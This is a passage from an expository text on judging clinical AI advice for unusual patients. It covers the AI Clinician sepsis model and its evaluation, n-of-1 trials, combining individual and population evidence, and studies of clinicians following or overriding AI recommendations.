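Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The AI Clinician, a program published in 2018, suggests both doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it with reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the series of decisions with the highest total reward:

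1. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one teaching hospital, divided each into four-hour periods and used 80% of the admissions to build the model. They sorted the periods into 750 "states" according to 48 recorded facts.
2. They sorted the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations.
3. For each state and combination of doses, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, survived or died.
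4. They set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death, and calculated which doses had the highest expected reward in each state.

With about 14 periods per patient, each combination of state and dose has roughly ten observations on average. The researchers excluded doses that doctors had rarely given, which makes the program safer but also keeps it close to existing practice.

The program was then tested on 79,073 admissions at other hospitals. Its decisions had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program suggested.

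Neither result shows that following the program would save lives. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, explain that severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, which can make early fluids look harmful. This is confounding, in which something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Adjusting for recorded severity helps, but doctors also respond to things that nobody records. Some patients whose doses differed from the program's suggestions may have been deteriorating in ways that only the doctor at the bedside could see.

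The estimated values may also depend on very few patients. No doctor had treated patients by the program's rules, so the researchers gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had made the same choices as the program. If a doctor had an even chance of agreeing with the program in each of 14 periods, only one patient in 16,384 would match it in all of them. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, report that a test of one sepsis policy on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

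Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that, scored in this way, a policy of giving no drugs at all usually beat the doctors. If a program disagrees with the doctors about the sickest patients, they argue, those patients hardly count towards its score. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They say the no-drug policy scored well because the method judged it only on patients who had received no drugs, and those were the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so its score did not come from leaving patients untreated. This is a fair reply to the charge that the program simply avoids treatment, but in making it the developers accept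 that the method can give a high score to a policy no doctor would follow. They call the program a proof of concept and say it is nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) measured how much of an apparent improvement can come from confounding. Rhee trained programs to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. By a standard evaluation, one program beat the doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002), on a scale where the best and worst final outcomes are 1.4 points apart. The score depended mainly on disability three months later, which depends heavily on the stroke's severity. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted by each patient's condition on arrival, the gain fell to 0.0025, which is compatible with no improvement (p = 0.291). The subtraction can also remove part of a real benefit, about a quarter by Rhee's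 estimate. Losing a quarter would still have left a gain of more than 0.007, so it does not explain most of the drop.

Randomised comparisons would avoid the problem because they would assign the program's treatment at random. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that the field has produced many treatment policies but little evidence of what happens when doctors use them.

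### Trials in one patient

An n-of-1 trial measures a treatment's effect in a single person by giving her both options in turn:

1. The doctor and patient choose two treatments, or a treatment and a placebo, and something to measure, such as a daily pain score.
2. They divide the trial into periods and randomise the order of treatments, usually in pairs. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (2024) gives ABBAABAB as an example. With AAAABBBB, a patient who dropped out halfway would have tried only one treatment.
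3. A pharmacy makes the treatments look the same, so that neither the patient nor the doctor knows which one she is taking.
4. The patient takes nothing between periods until the last treatment has left her body, which is called a washout. If stopping would be unsafe or take too long, the analyst can ignore the first part of each period instead.
5. The analyst compares her results on the two treatments.

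Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, describe the analysis with an equation that can be written for two treatments as

*Y* = *m* + *δA* + *βt* + *e*

*Y* is the patient's score on a given day, and *m* is her average on the comparison treatment when the trial begins. *A* is 1 on days when she takes the treatment being tested and 0 otherwise, so *δ* is that treatment's effect on her. *βt* allows for a steady improvement or decline over time *t*, and *e* is whatever remains. Scores from neighbouring days tend to be similar, so seven daily scores contain less information than seven unrelated ones, and the analysis has to account for this.

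*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of these trials in 200 people who had stopped, or were considering stopping, a statin because of muscle symptoms. Each person's trial had six two-month periods, three on atorvastatin and three on placebo. Patients rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 each day in the last week of each period, to keep the effects of the previous period out of the results. The 151 patients with scores for both treatments averaged 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. The estimated difference was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.14, so on average the statin did not make symptoms worse.

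The results for individuals are less certain. Of the 113 patients who discussed their results at the end, 17 had scored at least one point worse on the statin than on placebo, and the researchers told them that the statin might be contributing to their symptoms. Some of these differences were probably chance. If a patient's average score varied between periods with a standard deviation of one point for reasons unrelated to the statin, the difference between three statin and three placebo periods would have a standard error of 0.82 points. About 11% of people with no reaction to the statin, or 12 in 113, would then score at least a point worse on it. Many patients also left early, including 18 who withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms during a statin period and 13 who did so during a placebo period. Still, 74 of the 113 had gone back to taking statins or intended to, which they might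 not have done if they had seen only an average from other people.

According to Schmid and Yang, an n-of-1 trial is useful only when the illness is chronic and stable, the treatment works quickly and stops working soon after the patient stops taking it, and there is real doubt about which treatment is better. *Combined N-of-1 trials to investigate mexiletine in non-dystrophic myotonia* adds that the method is hardly applicable to surgery or to acute or fast-worsening illness. The recipient's possible heart attack meets almost none of these conditions, so her doctors can't try different treatments in turn and compare the results.

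### Combining one patient's result with a population's

A single patient's trial is usually too short to rely on alone, and a population average may not describe her. Statisticians combine the two by weighting each by its precision. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* describes this method as a form of inverse variance-weighted average.

Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by 5 points on average, and its true effect varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4. One patient's own trial finds an effect of 0, with a standard error of 3. The weight on her own result is

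4² / (4² + 3²) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

and the combined estimate is

0.64 × 0 + 0.36 × 5 = 1.8

Her trial found no benefit, but it was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a small one, so the best estimate is still a small benefit. The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.4, so the 95% range is about −3 to 6.5. If effects follow a bell curve, the chance that the drug helps her at all fell from 89% before her trial to 77% after it.

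The weight depends heavily on how much patients differ. If the standard deviation between patients were 1 instead of 4, her result of 0 would more probably be bad luck, so it would get a weight of only 0.10 and the estimate would be 4.5. If the standard deviation stayed at 4 but she contributed data from nine times as many periods, her standard error would fall to 1, the weight would rise to 0.94 and the estimate would fall to 0.3.

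Researchers can estimate how much a treatment's effect varies between patients by pooling many n-of-1 trials. Schmid and Yang analysed trials of special diets in children with inflammatory bowel disease and found that some diets reduced pain on average, but only a subset of the children benefited. For a child in such a group, the average would be a poor guide, and her own n-of-1 trial would be worthwhile.

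The calculation also assumes that the patient is typical of the population, which may not be true of an unusual patient. Many transplant recipients take ciclosporin to prevent rejection, and it raises blood levels of atorvastatin several-fold. The average from Herrett and colleagues' trials would therefore be a bad starting point for such a recipient with aching muscles, and her doctor should rely on it less than the formula suggests.

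### Searching for similar patients

If no trial covers a patient, a doctor can search hospital records for similar patients. In 2011 Jennifer Frankovich and colleagues at Stanford described such a search in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their patient was a 13-year-old girl with lupus who was losing protein through her kidneys and had an inflamed pancreas. They feared a blood clot, but found no good evidence on whether to give a child in her condition an anticoagulant. In under four hours they searched the records of 98 children with lupus and found 10 who had developed clots. Clots had been more common in children with complications like hers, so they gave her an anticoagulant within a day of her admission. She developed no clot and the drug did not harm her, though the doctors accepted that they might never know whether they had made the right decision.

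They learned about her risk of a clot from the search, but not how much an anticoagulant would reduce that risk in children like her. They had to rely on experience with other patients to judge the drug's effect.

Stanford later offered such searches as a consultation service. A doctor sent in a question, and a team of clinicians and data specialists returned a report on similar patients. The team completed about 100 consultations during its evaluation and said that some had informed a patient's care or changed hospital practice. This is good evidence that doctors want the service and that a hospital can provide it, but it does not show that patients did better as a result.

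Searches about treatment are harder, because they have to deal with confounding using very few patients. Suppose a search finds 40 heart-transplant recipients who came to an emergency department breathless, half of whom had an early angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The figures are invented:

| Condition on arrival | Deaths with early angiogram | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 6 of 15 (40%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
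| Less ill | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| All | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Overall, patients who had the angiogram were three times as likely to die. But doctors mostly chose it for the very ill, and within each row the patients who had it did slightly better. The comparison by row is fairer, but it depends on so few patients that one more survivor among the two very ill patients without an angiogram would reverse it.

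Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, which is the reference class problem again. Narrowing a search for transplant recipients by years since the operation, state of the arteries and current drugs could leave no matches. Fixing the criteria before anyone looks at the outcomes helps, because otherwise a doctor can keep changing the definition until the records support the treatment she already prefers.

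### Reasoning from mechanism

Heart transplant surgeons cut the nerves that carry heart pain, so a doctor can distrust a model that relies on chest pain to assess a recipient, even if she finds no matching patients. This reasoning concerns only what a missing symptom indicates, so it doesn't depend on how the rest of the body would react to a treatment. It gives the direction of the model's error, but not its size.

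Predictions about treatments need more steps, and any of them can fail. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, but in the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

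Intensive care has had similar disappointments. In their reply about the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could lead to worse long-term survival. They therefore rewarded the program for survival and ignored blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues object that a program trained this way cannot learn the basic link between low blood pressure and the need for treatment. Both points are reasonable. Short-term measures provide quick and plentiful data but can reward the wrong treatment. Survival matters to patients, but each patient provides only one result after dozens of decisions.

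Martin-Loeches and Zhang therefore want separate evidence that a mechanism is plausible, that a drug acts on its target and that patients benefit. In sepsis, two treatments restored patients' immune measurements, but this did not establish that the patients lived longer or recovered better. In the 2026 ImmunoSep trial, each patient's immune tests determined which of two drugs they were assigned. Organ function improved enough to meet the trial's threshold in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of those on placebo, but deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly.

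A case report can prove that something happens, but it is weaker evidence of how often. The report of a torn coronary artery in a breathless transplant recipient who had no chest pain disproves any rule that patients without chest pain have healthy coronary arteries. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counted the breathless recipients who turned out to have a chest infection, and journals are more likely to publish surprising cases. A report that a drug caused a symptom is more convincing if the symptom disappeared when the patient stopped the drug and came back when she restarted it. Stopping and restarting a drug in this way is an n-of-1 trial without randomisation or blinding.

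Mechanism is often most useful for choosing what to test. *Blueprint for clinical N-of-1 strategies with off-label precision treatments in monogenic epilepsies* (2025) proposes that, for epilepsies caused by a single faulty gene, doctors pick a drug that counteracts the known defect and add it to the patient's usual medicine. They would alternate the drug with a comparator in random order over two or more cycles. The blueprint generally recommends a placebo as the comparator, because if two active drugs gave the same result, the doctor could not tell whether both had worked or neither had.

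### What can help in minutes, days and months

Knowledge of mechanism is the only one of these kinds of evidence that the transplant recipient's doctor is likely to get within minutes, by asking about past operations and perhaps calling the transplant centre. The doctor might find a case report almost as quickly, and it could suggest a diagnosis that nobody had considered. Within a few hours, a second troponin test can show whether the patient's level is rising, so the doctor can compare it with her own earlier result instead of with other people's.

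A search for similar patients takes hours if somebody has already organised the records, and days otherwise. That is too slow for deciding whether to send her home, but it could inform a choice of treatment on the ward. An n-of-1 trial takes longer. Herrett and colleagues' trials lasted a year, while Schmid and Yang describe pain trials with periods of one or two weeks, and such trials could finish within a couple of months. She might later use an n-of-1 trial to find out whether a long-term medicine is causing a side effect.

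## Experiments on whether clinicians correct wrong advice

Asking about past operations can help the transplant recipient only if her doctor still has doubts after seeing the model's 2% estimate. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, could lead the doctor to send her home. Some researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, algorithm aversion. Experiments can measure both mistakes because the researchers know the right answer to every case.

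Few experiments use a model's mistakes about unusual patients. In the others, either researchers plant the errors or a model makes its own mistakes on ordinary or merely difficult cases. This matters because a transplant recipient gives her doctor clues that she is unusual, such as a long scar down her chest, while a planted error may come with no clues.

### Physicians who saw evidence against an AI's labels

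Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%.

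The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug 69.5 on average for the first group, which was too high, and 51 for the second, which was about right. They still withheld a useful drug from 44% of the second group.

The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients across the two groups.

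In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0. They probably credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. On average, each physician saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and 8 of the others recover after treatment. But each also left about 19 of the others untreated, and about 13 of those recovered, which should have raised doubts about the drug.

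The experiments are good evidence that labels affect both treatment and judgement, but weaker evidence that the physicians were irrational. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so trusting the labels was reasonable at first, though less so after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. Attributing the labels to an AI may not have mattered much, since the same team had found a similar pattern among members of the public without attributing them to one.

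The researchers planted these errors, and none of the patients was unusual, but the finding that it is hard to learn from outcomes still carries over to unusual patients. The physicians saw 60 results at once, whereas an emergency doctor may see only a few transplant recipients a year and never hear what happened to those who went home.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Clinicians could come to trust a heart-attack model in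 the same way, after using it on hundreds of ordinary patients, before it assesses a transplant recipient.

### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

A doctor whose diagnosis matches wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. A GPT-4o assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only 140.

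When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment it was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), so seeing the suggestion may have had no effect or a large one. In the 40%, doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestion.

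In the published counts, doctors' first diagnoses matched correct suggestions in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see them and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Agreement was therefore about 18 percentage points higher when doctors could see a correct suggestion and 16 points higher when they could see a wrong one. The doctors seem to have moved towards the assistant about equally whether it was right or wrong, and they benefited overall because it was right more often. The share of consultations in which one of their diagnoses was correct rose from 65% to 75%.

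The assistant made these errors on its own, on cases that doctors also find hard. This is closer to the recipient's situation than a planted error, but Cusacovich and colleagues did not test whether rare comorbidities caused the mistakes. In their study, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. Part of that contrast is probably an artefact, because they defined hard cases as those that unassisted doctors in the same study often got wrong. Some cases counted as hard only because those doctors happened to do badly on them, and would have looked easier with another group of doctors.

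### Lists, reasoning and citations

How a model presents its advice may affect how often doctors follow its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.

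| Format | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a correct diagnosis | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25–31% | 81–90% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five, judged by its first item | 63–80% | 75–88% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. The list also gave them less reasoning to check. Its apparent completeness explains why radiologists would stay within the list, but not why they so often chose its first item.

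The comparison also rests on few errors. GPT-4 was wrong about 5 of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, 7 when it gave a list and 4 when it reasoned step by step. Some of the mistakes in the lists may have been more convincing regardless of format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

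The experiment also left out very rare diagnoses known only from case reports, so it can't show which format is safest for patients who have them. Step-by-step reasoning could plausibly help the transplant recipient's doctor. If a model wrote that a heart attack was unlikely because she had no chest pain, a doctor who knew about the cut nerves could see the mistake. A list headed by "chest infection" would not reveal that mistake.

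Citations can make both good and bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) if at least one source seemed to support the model, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if none did.

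Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. The physicians judged the support themselves, and those who found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Relying on the sources was sensible on average, because the model was right 93% of the time when most raters saw support and 66% when they did not. The study covered ordinary errors on exam-style questions. For an unusual patient, an accurate source could still mislead. A guideline statement that the absence of chest pain makes a heart attack less likely would support the 2% estimate, even though it does not apply to a transplant recipient.

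### Rejection of correct advice

In some studies, rejecting correct advice causes more errors than following wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Of 1,034 decisions made with AI, 165 (16%) were wrong although the AI was right. The endoscopist abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong in only 20 decisions (2%).

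In 154 of those 165 decisions, the endoscopist was wrong without the AI and kept the same answer with it. Some endoscopists said the AI's suggestion "did not feel right". In the other 11, the endoscopist abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it, which looks more like inconsistency than distrust.

In a study of ear disease, rejecting advice appears to have lowered accuracy much more. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images alone and again three months later with a model's answers. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 assessments. They then accepted the model's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, in the other 104, 31.7% were correct.

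This comparison does not show the effect of rejecting a recommendation, because the accepted and rejected recommendations concerned different cases. Clinicians who accepted a recommendation gave the model's answer, so the 95.9% is the model's accuracy in those cases. Clinicians tended to reject the model's recommendations when they were wrong. Only 16 of the 395 accepted recommendations were wrong, compared with at least 33 of the 104 rejected ones. The second figure is a minimum because it counts only the cases in which the clinician's different answer was correct.

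A fairer comparison is between the clinicians' accuracy on these 104 diagnoses and the accuracy they would have had on the same diagnoses by accepting the model's answers. The model misdiagnosed 5 of the 100 images, so the 13 clinicians received 65 wrong recommendations in total. They accepted 16 of these, so at most 49 of the rejected recommendations were wrong. Accepting all 104 would therefore have produced between 55 and 71 correct diagnoses instead of 33. Rejecting the recommendations lowered accuracy by 21 to 37 percentage points, less than the 64 points suggested by the original comparison.

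Rejecting the model's advice lowered accuracy because the model was correct on 95% of the images. Yi and colleagues took the images from the hospital that supplied the development data and excluded any on which two experts disagreed, so the test probably contained few ears that were hard to diagnose. In patients for whom the model was usually wrong, rejecting its advice could raise accuracy.

Clinicians need to accept correct advice when they are wrong and keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. The counts from these studies can also be used to compare these two abilities. The ear study's results are ranges because its published counts have gaps.

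| Study | Took correct advice after a wrong answer | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Roser and colleagues | 86 of 240 (36%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Yi and colleagues | 84–87% | 68–72% |

In all three studies, clinicians gave up a correct answer in roughly three cases out of ten, although they differed greatly in how readily they took correct advice. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks were very different and the right-hand column is based on few cases. Still, it suggests that being slow to accept good advice does little to protect against bad advice.

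### Experts and novices

Experts usually resist wrong advice better than novices, but they also reject more advice that would have helped them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

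In the ear study, professors accepted the model's answer in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%. The professors were more accurate than the residents when working alone (79% against 65%) but less accurate with the model (90% against 94%). The study had only three professors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Length of training may also matter. In Jabbour and colleagues' study of acute breathing failure, wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

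These studies generally define an expert by years of practice, seniority or specialty, but for a patient with a rare comorbidity, the relevant expertise is in that comorbidity. An emergency physician with 20 years' experience may know less about transplanted hearts than a junior doctor who has just worked on a transplant ward. None of these experiments compared doctors by their expertise in a patient's comorbidity.

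### Tested remedies

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of showing clinicians the model's certainty. In one, this improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the model was highly certain. This suggests that showing certainty could make clinicians do worse with the transplant recipient, because the model would appear highly certain about her.

In the same review, 13 studies measured how explaining the advice affected performance. Five found that performance improved, six found no effect and two found that it got worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

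Asking for the clinician's view first is meant to stop the model's answer from shaping it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 physicians to see a language model's analysis before or after forming their own. Average scores were 85% for physicians who saw the model's analysis first and 82% for those who formed their own first, compared with 75% for physicians' initial answers without the model. The 3-point difference was not significant (95% interval −2 to 8). On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored about 9 points higher.

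The order may still matter when the model is wrong. The model alone scored about as well as the physicians did with it, so they had relatively little bad advice to resist. Assessing the case before seeing the model's advice protects physicians against its errors, but it can also make them keep their own mistakes.

The physicians who went first also pasted their answers into the model, and Everett and colleagues noticed signs that the model was copying them in its supposedly independent analysis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026) tested this with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. When a clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and about zero for Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning.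 When the notes contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20 points more often, but some of that increase came from copying the notes.

Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure, and this restored accuracy in all three. A simpler precaution would be for the doctor to write down a diagnosis and not share it with the model until the model has answered. If she first tells the model that a transplant recipient probably has a chest infection, it may repeat her opinion, and she may mistake that for an independent one.

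### Advice on complicated sepsis cases

The closest test of advice on unusual patients is *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), an intensive care study that began with a model that recommends fluids and vasopressors. Across 6,928 patients whose records had not been used to build the model, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. This advantage was significantly smaller, and possibly reversed, for patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems. It did not shrink in the same way for patients who were simply very ill. These estimates are only a rough guide because they rely on the same kind of weighting that made the AI Clinician's results hard to interpret.

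The researchers then wrote up six complicated cases from real records and gave them to 228 critical-care physicians. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the model's advice.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
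| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice made physicians perform significantly better or worse than those working alone. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians from poor advice.

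The physicians showed automation bias. A single recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8% to 27%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. However, many who saw poor advice chose a neighbouring treatment, for example keeping the recommended amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. These choices were much more likely to be among the best-rated treatments than choices further from the advice. A few physicians said the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

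For the transplant recipient, a neighbouring choice might be to keep her in the department for a second troponin test instead of sending her home. But a complicated patient may still resemble the patients in the development data, and six cases cannot represent every kind of rare patient. The physicians also read detailed descriptions with examination and imaging findings from the patients' notes, whereas the model used only structured data. The results suggest that doctors can improve on poor advice when they have the important facts, but do not show that a doctor would look for a transplant that nobody had recorded.

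## Hospital records of clinicians overriding models

Hospital records show what clinicians do when a mistake can harm a real patient, but unlike experiments, they often don't show whether an override was right.

### Missing outcomes

Suppose the transplant recipient's doctor follows the 2% estimate and sends her home. If she has a heart attack that night and an ambulance takes her to a different hospital, the first hospital may never learn that its model was wrong. If the doctor overrides the model and keeps her in, further blood tests will show whether she is having a heart attack. The hospital therefore learns more about patients whose doctors overrode the model than about those sent home. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Treatment can also hide what would have happened without it. If a doctor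 overrides a model and gives a drug that prevents a clot, the override looks unnecessary.

Doctors also don't choose at random which patients to make exceptions for. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk of a heart attack, and doctors override it for the 50 who look most unwell. Ten of those 50 are having a heart attack, compared with 10 of the other 950. The model is right on average, and the doctors chose their exceptions well. But a higher proportion of the 50 would probably die, because more of them were having heart attacks, so comparing death rates could make overriding the model look dangerous. Assuming that another 50 overrides would find another 10 heart attacks would also be a mistake. They would probably find far fewer, because the doctors had already picked the patients who looked most unwell.

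### Radiologists and AI warnings of lung clots

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists at an American hospital system as it introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and kills more than 30% of untreated patients. The radiologists make the diagnosis, while the AI examines each CT scan and, if it detects a clot, moves the scan up the queue and highlights the suspicious area.

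The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites from 2012 to 2024. The sites introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022, and its predictions are available for 53,880 scans:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists rejected about 16% of the AI's positive findings (roughly 940 scans) and about 2% of its negative ones (roughly 850 scans). The counts are similar because the AI found no clot in nearly nine out of ten scans.

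In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of positive findings. The rate fell to about 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned how accurate the AI was or developed automation bias. The records can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody independently checked which of the rejected findings were right.

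Individual radiologists differed widely. In the fifth year, the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more of the positive findings, while the median radiologist rejected none. Chance probably exaggerates this spread, since some radiologists read very few scans. If every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting a finding, about 11% of those who saw only four in a year would reject at least half. Rejection rates had no clear relation to years of experience. Women rejected 12% of positive findings on average and men 18%, but this was one of several comparisons and the evidence for a difference is modest (p = 0.037).

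Radiologists who opened the highlighted image showing the AI's evidence least often and those who opened it most often both rejected about 19% of positive findings, while a group in between rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists were ignoring the AI and others were examining its output closely enough to find its mistakes. If so, two radiologists with the same override rate could differ greatly in how often their overrides are correct.

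### What a later scan can show

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot in only 48 of these patients, and the AI alone had flagged a clot in 26.

| Result of the second scan | Radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot | AI alone had flagged a clot |
|---|---|---|
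| Neither found a clot | 26 (54%) | 17 (65%) |
| Both found a clot | 7 (15%) | 8 (31%) |
| Only the radiologist found one | 15 (31%) | 1 (4%) |
| Only the AI found one | 0 | 0 |

The radiologists may have been right even in the 26 cases where a clot they had diagnosed was absent from the second scan. A patient with that diagnosis normally takes an anticoagulant, which stops the clot from growing while the body dissolves it. *Correlation between anticoagulant initiation time and thrombolysis at 30 days* reports that 54.63% of treated clots had completely dissolved after 30 days. *Diagnostic Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism in COVID-19* describes a Dutch study in which 84% of patients were free of clots after six months. So even if all 48 diagnoses had been correct, about half of the second scans might have been clear.

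That comparison is rough because many patients had their second scan before day 30, when less of the clot would have dissolved. The review *The Aftermath of Pulmonary Embolism* also finds that estimates of how quickly clots disappear vary with the study's design and the type of scan. The hospital system's records provide a better comparison. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of second scans. The absence of a clot on the second scan is therefore weak evidence against the first diagnosis.

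When the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding, a clear second scan is somewhat stronger evidence that there was no clot at the first, because the patient had probably not been treated. But small clots can dissolve without treatment. In the nine patients diagnosed with a clot on the second scan, the first radiologist may have missed it, or it may have formed between the scans.
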